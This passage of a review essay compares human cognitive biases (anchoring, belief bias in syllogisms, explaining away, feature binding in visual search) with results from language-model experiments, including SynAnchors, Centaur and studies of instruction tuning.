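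People may also stop adjusting early because a larger adjustment seems extreme. In one experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the most the experimenters allowed than when the maximum was 15. The maximum gives no information about which answers are plausible, but a maximum of 6 makes an adjustment of 6 look extreme.

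### Does the anchor bring facts to mind?

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility as an explanation of anchoring. On this account, a person deciding whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles considers the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long and thinks of facts that fit, such as how far the United States extends from north to south. Those facts are still easy to recall when she makes her estimate.

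Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. Some students compared the height of the gate with 150 metres or 25 metres, and then estimated either its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When the dimension changed, the difference was only 0.24 standard deviations. Number priming doesn't explain this drop, because the numbers were the same in both cases, and neither does scale distortion, because all the answers were in metres.

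Their next experiment reversed the effect. Students who had compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C then gave lower estimates for Hawaii than students who had compared it with −50°C. Each condition in these two experiments had only eight people, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable.

A larger experiment timed 67 people as they made their estimates. They took about a third less time after a plausible anchor than after an absurd one, as expected if the comparison had already brought relevant facts to mind. But absurd anchors, such as a length of 45,000 km for the German river Elbe, shifted estimates at least as much as plausible ones. People don't need facts about the Elbe to reject that number, so selective accessibility does not easily explain this result. Strack and Mussweiler had suggested that people might adjust from an absurd anchor to the nearest plausible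 value, but the slower answers after absurd anchors made them doubt that the process was so simple.

In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, people who had compared New York's average annual temperature with 102°F gave higher estimates of its winter temperature than people who made no comparison, but not of its summer temperature. Comparing it with −4°F lowered only the summer estimates. Selective accessibility explains this pattern. The high anchor makes people think of hot days, which they would think of anyway when estimating the summer temperature, so it raises only their winter estimates. The other accounts don't obviously explain the difference.

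The account has also lost some of its most direct evidence that anchors bring matching facts to mind. Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2000 that people recognised the names of expensive cars faster after considering a high anchor for the price of a car, and the names of cheap ones faster after a low anchor. Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring*, could not reproduce this. Röseler and colleagues now call the account falsified, but that seems too strong while its rivals cannot explain the New York result.

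### Does the anchor change the scale?

Frederick and Mochon (2012), in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*, proposed that an anchor changes the number a person uses to describe an object, but not her idea of the object. On this account, 1,000 pounds sounds heavier to her after she has thought about a 20-pound animal. If she then estimates a giraffe's weight, she pictures the same giraffe as she would have otherwise but gives a lower number. An anchor in pounds should therefore affect estimates in pounds but not, for example, ratings of heaviness from 1 to 7.

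The scale distortion account also implies that other numbers on the same scale should interfere with the anchor's effect. In *Anchoring without Scale Distortion*, people considered an anchor, then answered twelve questions about different values on the same scale before making the corresponding estimate. The anchor still shifted the estimate, but the value they had considered immediately beforehand had little effect. The anchor's effect in this experiment seems to have been tied to a particular object, which fits selective accessibility better than a change in the whole scale.

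### Is a bare number enough?

In the experiments described so far, people compared the anchor with some quantity before making an estimate. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a number can affect an estimate without that comparison. They gave each student an ID number between 1928 and 1935, had them copy it and check something about it, and then asked how many physicians the local phone book listed.

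The ID number had a larger effect on students' estimates of the number of physicians when their task required more attention to it. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect as a correlation, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. It was 0.16 for students who checked only the colour of the ink, 0.29 for those who checked whether the ID was above 1920 or 1940, and 0.48 for those who compared the ID with the number of physicians. Of the students with ID numbers, 79% said the number had not affected their answer, but their average estimate was 322, compared with 221 in a control group that had no number.

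Brewer and Chapman (2002) later had trouble reproducing this kind of anchoring and titled their paper *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*. Replications have gone worse for a related finding by Critcher and Gilovich (2008), that numbers people merely come across, such as one in a product's name, also shift their estimates. People would supposedly pay more, for example, for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. According to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, the large replication project Many Labs 2 found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no reliable effect in three further studies.

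These failures are consistent with Wilson and colleagues' hypothesis that people must pay enough attention to the number for it to affect their estimates. They also matter when comparing language models with people. The prompt about a slot machine and a pelican's weight, for example, doesn't ask the model to compare the number with the weight, so it resembles the ID experiment more than the wheel experiment. Without such a question, the effect in people is smaller and less reliable, so a model that anchored strongly on this kind of prompt might be less like people than its score suggests.

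### Belief and logic

For the content effect, the classic data come from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They gave people valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. One valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion was that no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, and therefore some cigarettes are not addictive. Averaged over three experiments, people accepted the arguments at these rates:

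| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers. Belief changed acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 33 for valid ones. Evans and colleagues considered whether people accept believable conclusions without much thought and check the logic mainly when they dislike a conclusion. This idea developed into a dual-process account, in which a fast response based on belief competes with slower reasoning that can override it. If this account is right, people with less time should rely more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found this in *Rapid Responding Increases Belief Bias* when they gave people ten seconds to answer.

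Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that belief may not affect the quality of reasoning at all. They used signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to a person and that she answers "valid" if its strength exceeds a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap. If the strength of both kinds varies equally, one can measure a person's ability to tell them apart by converting the acceptance rates to z-scores (positions on a standard bell curve) and subtracting:

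d′ = z(acceptance of valid arguments) − z(acceptance of invalid arguments)

Believable: 1.227 − 0.553 ≈ 0.67

Unbelievable: 0.151 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.43

By this measure, people in the 1983 experiments reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions. But if the strength of valid arguments varies about 1.7 times as much as that of invalid ones, all four acceptance rates fit a single level of reasoning ability, with belief changing only the threshold for accepting a conclusion. The four rates can't show whether this assumption or the measure's own is right.

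Dube and colleagues therefore also asked people how confident they were. They counted only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances to get the acceptance rates at a strict threshold, then included less confident ones to get the rates at looser thresholds. They plotted the acceptance rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid ones at each threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions were essentially the same, so the researchers concluded that belief changes people's willingness to answer "valid" but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

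Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the shape of such curves depends partly on how people use a confidence scale. They argued that the data could also fit a model in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion the same year. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, then found that belief did affect accuracy on complex syllogisms, though not on simple ones. This effect disappeared under time pressure and among people with lower cognitive capacity.

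A 2018 meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues, covering 22 studies and 993 people, found no general effect of belief on accuracy but confirmed that the effect depends on individual differences. It also found no systematic sign of the unequal variation in the calculation above, which makes it harder to attribute the 1983 rates to the threshold alone. The threshold explanation seems to hold for many people on many problems, but not for everyone.

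Even where it holds, it does not fully settle which process is at work. If a believable conclusion made every argument seem stronger by the same amount, acceptance rates would change exactly as they would if people lowered their threshold for accepting an argument by that amount. This is a small example of the mimicry that Anderson described.

### Naming an effect and explaining it

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that much of this research had mistaken names for explanations. He considered terms such as "representativeness", "availability" and "anchoring" too vague to explain judgements, because they do not specify a process or when it operates. A researcher can therefore apply them after the fact to almost any result. For example, if "anchoring" means only that estimates move towards a number, it cannot explain why they do.

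Kahneman and Tversky responded to earlier versions of this criticism in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, published in the same issue of *Psychological Review*. They argued that researchers can test a heuristic without a model of the process behind it. For instance, people using the representativeness heuristic judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, and researchers can measure resemblance separately from judgments of probability. In their 1973 study, one group ranked nine fields of study by how closely a student called Tom W. resembled the typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

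This answer works well for representativeness, because the rankings could have turned out to be unrelated. It works less well for anchoring, because the experimenter chooses the anchor and the shift towards it is what needs explaining. Strack and Mussweiler had made a similar point in a footnote, calling anchoring "less a heuristic and more an effect" and suggesting that different mechanisms might produce it in different experiments.

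Several of those mechanisms may also operate in the same person. Simmons and colleagues point out that someone who recalls facts that fit an anchor can still adjust away from it. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* takes this position in its title. One functional definition can therefore cover several human processes, so the claim that a model anchors by "the human mechanism" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one.

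If selective accessibility causes a model's anchoring, the model should reproduce the New York pattern, and a strong effect from an irrelevant ID number would need another explanation. For the content effect, a model that lowers its threshold for accepting any believable conclusion uses a different process from one that checks the logic only when the conclusion is unbelievable. The claim that a model shares at least one of several human processes is much weaker, because each process added to the list is another way for the model to match by accident.

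## Behavioural experiments: where models match people and where they differ

Researchers started giving language models psychologists' tests of bias soon after the models could handle questions in ordinary language. In one of the first such studies, Binz and Schulz (2023) reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, showed some of the same biases as people. In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues cite several studies, including one Hagendorff published in 2023, in which human-like errors were common in one generation of models and had largely disappeared in the next. They suggest that newer models may reason too well to be misled by questions designed to mislead people, or that the questions may have appeared in the training data.

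Anchoring has lasted longer, and researchers have measured it in many models.

### Anchoring in eleven models

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidates from a few human-written examples. Human annotators then kept questions with answers that they could look up but that models were unlikely to know.

Sixty of the questions follow the procedure of the wheel experiment. For example, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. The other forty only mention an unrelated number before the question. The question about a pelican's weight, for example, follows a mention of a slot machine that stopped on 114.

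For each comparison question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after a low anchor and 100 after a high one (30 for Qwen3, to save money). They discarded the highest and lowest 15%, calculated the anchoring index from the medians and applied their threshold of 0.4. For the unrelated numbers, they paired answers given with the number and answers given without it, and calculated a relative error:

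relative error = average of |answer with number − answer without| / answer without

Here a question counted as anchored if the error exceeded 0.2 and the difference was significant.

| Model | Average anchoring index | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
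| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |

Each of the eleven models anchored on between 22% and 61% of the questions. The two with the lowest shares, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of the figures for small models are based on very little data, because Huang and colleagues dropped a question if a model gave too few usable answers. The percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B imply that only two of the 60 comparison questions counted.

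Huang and colleagues conclude that most models anchor as much as people or more, taking 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual human range on the anchoring index. In their results, four models fall within that range, two are just above it and five are below it, including the three most capable, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The human range comes from earlier experiments that used other questions. Since the index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks, a fair comparison would give people and models the same anchors.

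Eight of the eleven models anchored on a smaller share of the questions with unrelated numbers than of the questions that asked for a comparison. Similarly, a number affects people less if they don't compare it with anything. The two shares rest on different measures, so the scoring may account for part of the gap. The comparison could also work as a hint. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 a sensible number, whereas a number from a slot machine has no connection to a question about pelicans. Selective accessibility would explain the pattern in the table, but so would models treating the number in the comparison as a hint.

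Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two of the models. Telling them to think carefully did not help, as the share of anchored questions rose from 35% to 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. They then had the models write down a standard for their answer and answer with it in mind. On the comparison questions, this halved the share for Llama, from 38% to 19%, and cut it from 43% to about 35% for Qwen. On the questions with unrelated numbers, however, the share rose in both models.

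### What the scores count

Since Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the index, a question can count as anchored even if the estimates move the wrong way. Suppose a model estimates 48% after an anchor of 10 and 22% after an anchor of 65:

|22 − 48| / (65 − 10) = 26 / 55 ≈ 0.47

That is above the threshold. But only a few questions had negative values, so a signed index would probably lower the shares only a little.

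The measure for unrelated numbers has a bigger problem, because it does not use the number. If a model puts a pelican at 8 kg, and mentioning the slot machine's 114 changes this to 5 kg, the relative error is 3/8, the same as if the answer had risen to 11 kg. Random variation also adds to the error. If a model answers 5 kg half the time and 10 kg the other half, whether or not the prompt mentions a slot machine, the four possible pairs of answers have errors of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. These average 0.375, nearly twice the threshold, even though the number has no effect.

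The significance test should reject most such cases, but it doesn't measure the size of a shift, so a small real shift in a model with erratic answers can be mistaken for a large one. This could explain some of the high shares among the smallest models, whose answers are likely to vary more.

A signed index for both procedures, with a low and a high version of each unrelated number, would remove these problems at little cost.

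### Do stronger models anchor less?

SynAnchors suggests that newer models are less influenced by hints, but Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints influenced GPT-4 and GPT-4o more consistently than the older GPT-3.5. On one question, the hints in two versions of the prompt differed by 800,505. GPT-4o's answers also differed by 800,505, so it seems to have adopted the hint. GPT-3.5's answers differed by about 505,000.

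Lou and Sun think that weaker models give more random answers, which makes the effect less stable. This randomness hides a consistent shift in their test but would raise the relative error in SynAnchors, so part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Another part may come from the cues, because Lou and Sun used facts and experts' opinions as hints, and a model may be right to move towards an expert's figure.

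Prior knowledge also affects how much an anchor shifts an answer. A person who remembers how many countries there are in Africa will be little influenced by a number from a wheel of fortune, and larger models have usually memorised more facts. SynAnchors' annotators looked for questions that common models could not answer, but the strongest models may still have had a better idea of the range. A stronger model could therefore have a lower index just because it is surer of its own guess, even if it combines that guess with the anchor in the same way as a weaker model. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models, and people, that are equally uncertain about the answer.

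Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. They collected more than 2.8 million responses on eight biases and found average rates of biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3%. Larger models tended to be less biased. How much less is unclear, because according to the abstract a larger size can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while according to the introduction it reduces bias by up to 39.5%.

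Knipper and colleagues classify each answer by itself as biased, unbiased or unrelated. In one of their examples, the model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asked how many people live in Florida. They count an answer in the hundreds of thousands as biased, since the population exceeds 20 million. But a model could also give such an answer because it has no information about Florida. Finding out whether the 130,000 made a difference would require asking the question again with another number or none.

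Some answers labelled as biased are not clearly errors. In one example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. Guessing that the person in the shirt is the therapist is labelled representativeness bias. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence and the guess is a good one. A person and a model could therefore both make this guess without sharing a bias.

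### Wording and answer format

Knipper and colleagues wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with added background facts. More detail reduced most biases, by up to 14.9% for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind), but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character) by up to 8.8%. Testing only one wording would have given a different ranking of the biases. Scores also varied widely between biases within a single model. Phi-3.5-mini avoided confirmation bias in 99% of its answers but framing bias in only 26%, so calling it "biased like people" makes little sense without naming the bias.

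How researchers collect the answers can matter as much as the wording. SynAnchors prompts models to avoid full sentences and never refuse, which leaves an ordinary model no room to reason before it gives a number. Knipper and colleagues allow free answers, then use a program to identify the choice by looking for phrases that resemble each option and for positive or negative words nearby. The program could easily misclassify an answer such as "driving feels safer, but flying is the better choice".

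Researchers can avoid both problems if they have access to a model's probabilities. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six openly available models gave to candidate answers. The anchors mostly had the expected effect, though its strength varied substantially between models. People's answers don't come with such probabilities, so the method is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

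### Questions a model has seen before

Textbooks, articles and web pages have described the wheel-of-fortune experiment many times since 1974, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes many of these descriptions. Researchers call this problem contamination. In most tests of ability, it inflates the score because the training data contains the right answers. In a test of bias, it could make a human bias appear or disappear. A model trained on reports that people said 25% and 45% may repeat those figures, while one trained on warnings about anchoring may give an estimate that the wheel doesn't affect.

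Researchers usually write new questions to keep models from relying on examples they may have seen in training. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch and checked that models did not already know the answers, and Valencia-Clavijo used alternative questions and anchors. Their results make it unlikely that models anchor only on famous examples. Even with new questions, however, a model may have learned what usually follows the standard format of an anchoring experiment, which asks "higher or lower?" before asking for an estimate.

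Replacing the words altogether is a stricter test. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) swapped meaningful names such as "interest rates" for random ten-character strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so the models were unlikely to have read about the causal relationships in the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way with either version, and adding irrelevant sentences made little difference. Smaller and older models were more sensitive to such changes, though many became more consistent when they reasoned step by step before answering.

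### Two human errors that most models lack

Dettki and colleagues found some of the clearest differences between models and people in a study of reasoning about cause and effect. Suppose a car can fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty, and the two causes are independent. If the car won't start and the tank turns out to be empty, a flat battery becomes less likely, since the empty tank already accounts for the failure. This inference is called explaining away, and people do too little of it. They also tend to think that a flat battery makes an empty tank more likely even when they don't know whether the car starts, although the two causes are independent.

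Dettki and colleagues compared more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several versions of Gemini 2.5, with 48 students from an earlier experiment. Everyone answered 11 kinds of question about two causes and one effect, with stories about the economy, the weather or society. Explaining away is the difference between two of the judgements:

explaining away = P(battery flat, given no start and a full tank) − P(battery flat, given no start and an empty tank)

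The students' average was about 0.1. Most models scored well above that, and most also treated the causes as independent, though a minority made the human error. Yet the correlation between models' and people's answers across all 11 kinds of question reached as high as 0.85. A model's answers can therefore correlate highly with people's overall even if it doesn't make the errors characteristic of human judgement.

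It is less certain that the students were wrong. The stories gave no probabilities, so everyone had to make assumptions. Dettki and colleagues describe the answers with a formula in which each cause that is present has a chance m of producing the effect, and unmentioned causes produce it with a chance b:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m)ⁿ, where n is the number of causes present

(The formula here gives both causes the same strength, which the original does not require.) In an example with invented numbers, two people make different assumptions, but both think each cause is present half the time.

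| Assumptions | Battery flat, if the tank is full | Battery flat, if the tank is empty | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes, few others (m = 0.8, b = 0.1) | 89% | 54% | 0.35 |
| Weaker causes, many others (m = 0.6, b = 0.4) | 66% | 54% | 0.11 |

Both people reason perfectly, but the second answers like the average student. She thinks that cars often fail to start for reasons nobody mentioned, so a full tank gives her little reason to blame the battery. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to the real answers, people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models, which kept closely to the stated rules. Part of the difference may therefore lie in how people and models read the question. Unmentioned causes of this kind don't explain the other human error, because the battery and the tank stay independent under both sets of assumptions.

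Most of the models make neither error, even though they learned from text by people who make both. Models therefore do not automatically copy human errors from their training text. When a model does share a bias with people, the bias needs a more specific explanation than the fact that people wrote the training data.

### Searching a picture

Many current models accept images as well as text, so researchers can test them with experiments on vision. People find a green circle among red circles equally fast, however many red circles there are. But each added letter makes a green L among red Ls and green Ts slower to find, because people have to check the letters more or less one by one. If they don't have time to do that, they make more errors as the number of letters grows.

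Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave both tasks to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found the circle, even among 50 other objects. When the target shared one feature with each kind of distractor, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and much lower with more. This resembles how people perform when they are prevented from searching item by item.

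In people, the explanation is the binding problem. The visual system represents colours and shapes separately and has to work out which colour belongs to which shape. With many objects at once, it mixes up the features, and a person may see a red square where there was a green square and a red circle. This account also implies that objects with more varied features should interfere less, because they overlap less. Campbell and colleagues tested this by having models count objects. The models were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects looked alike, which suggests that the number of objects was not the only difficulty.

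This is a process signature, and a better one than most anchoring studies provide. It is evidence for a shared process at a fairly abstract level, in which objects that a system represents with the same set of features interfere with one another. In *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, Ananthaswamy points out in connection with this study that having a hypothesis that explains the behaviour is different from identifying the components responsible for it. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) has since examined the representations inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and attributes the model's errors to the same kind of interference.

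Newer models mostly avoid this failure. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested six model configurations on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Among models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it answered immediately and 98% when it could reason first.

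Since models have no reaction times like people's, Wick counted the tokens they used for reasoning. GPT-5.5 used about the same number on the easy task however many letters were shown, but more on the hard task as letters were added. Its token counts correlated at 0.73 with people's reaction times. Claude Opus 4.8 found the target almost as reliably with a median of about five tokens. If it compares the letters at all, it does so within its layers rather than in written reasoning.

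Even GPT-5.5 differed from people in whether absent or present targets took more effort. People take longer per letter when the target is absent (25.7 milliseconds) than when it is present (9.2), because they have to check more of the picture. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens per letter when the target was absent (2.94) than when it was present (4.98). Wick takes this to mean that models don't scan the display as people do. But when GPT-5.5 had to find a black T among black Ls, it showed the human pattern, using 12.5 tokens per letter for absent targets and 3.8 for present ones. The reversal may therefore be specific to the coloured displays rather than a general feature of how the model searches. Wick, an independent researcher, used only 25 images per condition, so the exact token counts per letter are uncertain.

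Wick's models were also 97% and 99% accurate at counting, but they never had to count more than four targets. The earlier models' accuracy had dropped sharply at six or more objects, so these results do not show that newer models have overcome the limit.

The newest models in the anchoring tests above date from 2025, and none is as recent as these three. The change in visual search is a reason not to assume that the anchoring results still hold.

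### Equal scores, different patterns

Two systems can get the same score on a task in different ways. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, looked for such differences in 30 short tasks from psychology and web security. They analysed results from 97 people and 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked as agents, receiving screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type.

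On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. Rmus and colleagues then measured how each participant had behaved during the task. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, for instance, they measured how often someone stayed with a deck after winning or left it after losing. For each task, they trained a classifier to distinguish people from agents using these patterns. They evaluated it by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. The average AUC on the 13 tasks was 0.88 with the patterns and 0.55 with the scores alone, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

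The figure for scores is low partly because Rmus and colleagues selected these tasks for having similar scores. The classifier also had several measurements when it used patterns but only one number when it used scores. On the remaining 17 tasks, where scores did differ, it did only slightly better with patterns (0.87) than with scores (0.80). Some of the patterns may reflect equipment more than thinking, because a person moves a mouse while looking at the screen, whereas a separate program carried out the agents' clicks. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, whose name suggests an interest in telling people from machines.

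Even so, equal scores clearly hid large differences in behaviour. The word "process" in the title needs care because the patterns are still behaviour, described in finer detail. A match in them would support a detailed claim about responses but leave open what happened inside the model.

Rmus and colleagues' second experiment demonstrates why. They trained models to imitate people in three of the tasks. One method taught a model to predict each human choice. The other added a penalty for every pattern in which the model's average differed from the human average:

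penalty = sum of weight × ((model's average − human average) / human standard deviation)²

They then measured each model's distance from people in standard deviations. The three commercial agents, without further training, were between 1.07 and 1.65 away. The first method brought models to an average of 0.40, and the second to 0.22. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.06 with the second method. After this training, a classifier labelled 66% of the models' sessions as human, on average over five model sizes. That share fell to 20% on a task not used in training.

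Anyone who knows which pattern of responses a test measures can train a model to produce it, and the model may not resemble people beyond that test.

### Centaur

Training to match people has gone furthest with Centaur, the model that learned from more than ten million human choices. In the preprint *Centaur* (2024), Binz and colleagues compared its predictions with those of established psychological models, each designed for one kind of experiment. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person then made. Lower is better. The psychological models averaged 0.56, and Centaur did better by 0.13:

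e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57

e^(−0.43) ≈ 0.65

The psychological models gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and Centaur gave them about 65%. In the final paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur beat the existing models in 159 of 160 experiments, according to the critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*. People disagree about whether Centaur is a model of the mind, but few dispute that its predictions are impressive.

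Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition" rather than a model of human cognition. They note that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that Binz and colleagues toned down this claim in the published version.

Other critics point to human limits that Centaur lacks. People can hold about three or four items in working memory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes scoring models against the constraints in theories of human learning. Centaur earns no credit for human-like memory limits under this scheme, because it can consult everything in its prompt without decay or interference. Science (2025) reports that critics found similar problems in Centaur's behaviour, such as recalling far too many digits and responding with superhuman reaction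 times. This behavioural evidence seems stronger to me, because a system with unlimited storage could still learn to act as though its memory were small, and Centaur apparently has not.

When the paper came out, before most of these criticisms, Binz told The New York Times (2025) about an experiment in which people watched two players in games similar to rock, paper, scissors. The observers could work out human players' strategies and predict their moves, but struggled when a statistical equation generated the moves. Centaur had the same trouble, and Binz concluded that it had "picked up on some kind of things that are important for human cognition".

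The result rules out the idea that Centaur is just a powerful predictor of any sequence of choices. It is weaker evidence that Centaur works through a human process, because a system that had only learned regularities in what people choose would also do worse on choices without those regularities. The preprint's finding that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour has the same weakness.

The experiments by Rmus and colleagues provide a more independent check on Centaur. In three tasks, its patterns of behaviour were 0.44 standard deviations from people's, much closer than those of the commercial agents, and the classifier labelled 44% of its sessions as human. Centaur had therefore learned some of the finer patterns of human behaviour from training on choices alone, but the problems with reworded tasks and missing instructions that Richardson and colleagues describe remain.

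Centaur could reproduce biases such as anchoring or the content effect very accurately without being much evidence about the human process. Its developers trained it to match people's choices, including their errors, so we would expect a match whether or not it shares that process, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

Centaur can still help psychologists find the human process. Binz and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 describe a strategy that might explain how people choose between two products with different ratings, and turned it into a simple model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple model did not. They used these to write an improved model that predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did and that a reader can understand. Used this way, Centaur only has to be accurate about what people choose. The explanation comes from the improved model,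 which psychologists can then test on people.

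## Training experiments: where a model's biases come from

Centaur reproduces people's choices because its developers trained it to. Nobody set out to make ordinary chatbots anchor on irrelevant numbers, so the source of their biases is less obvious. The biases could come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They could also come from the instruction tuning that follows, or from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The finished model's answers can look the same in each case, so researchers have to change one factor, keep the others fixed and see whether the bias changes.

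### Before and after instruction tuning

The simplest experiment compares a base model with its tuned version. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for the content effect and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is the preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. The decoy effect is the tendency to choose one option over another more often when a third, clearly worse than the first, is added.

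Each test has a treatment version, which contains whatever triggers the bias, and a control version without it. For the content effect, the control arguments use made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", so beliefs about the world have nothing to work on. The score compares how often the model gives a target answer:

bias score = share of target answers in treatment − share of target answers in control

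Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as people's. For the content effect, the target is the correct answer, and belief and logic agree in the treatment arguments. A model scores 0.2 if it accepts 90% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 70% of valid arguments in made-up words.

| Model | Certainty effect | Content effect, valid arguments | Content effect, invalid arguments |
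|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci), base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003), tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All nine scores were higher after tuning, although T5's rise on the certainty effect was not significant. The decoy results were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases.

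A base model can also have a bias score near zero because it can't do the task. On the decoy questions, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, and a model that ignores the content of a question can't show a bias that depends on that content. Among the GPT-3 models, bias rose with accuracy on the logic questions. The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a few candidate answers.

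One result suggests that tuning isn't always necessary for a bias to appear. Base Mistral's score on the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices to show the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The tuned version scored about the same without such examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the base model must already have been able to produce the bias. The other base models' scores stayed low.

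### Swapping the tuning data

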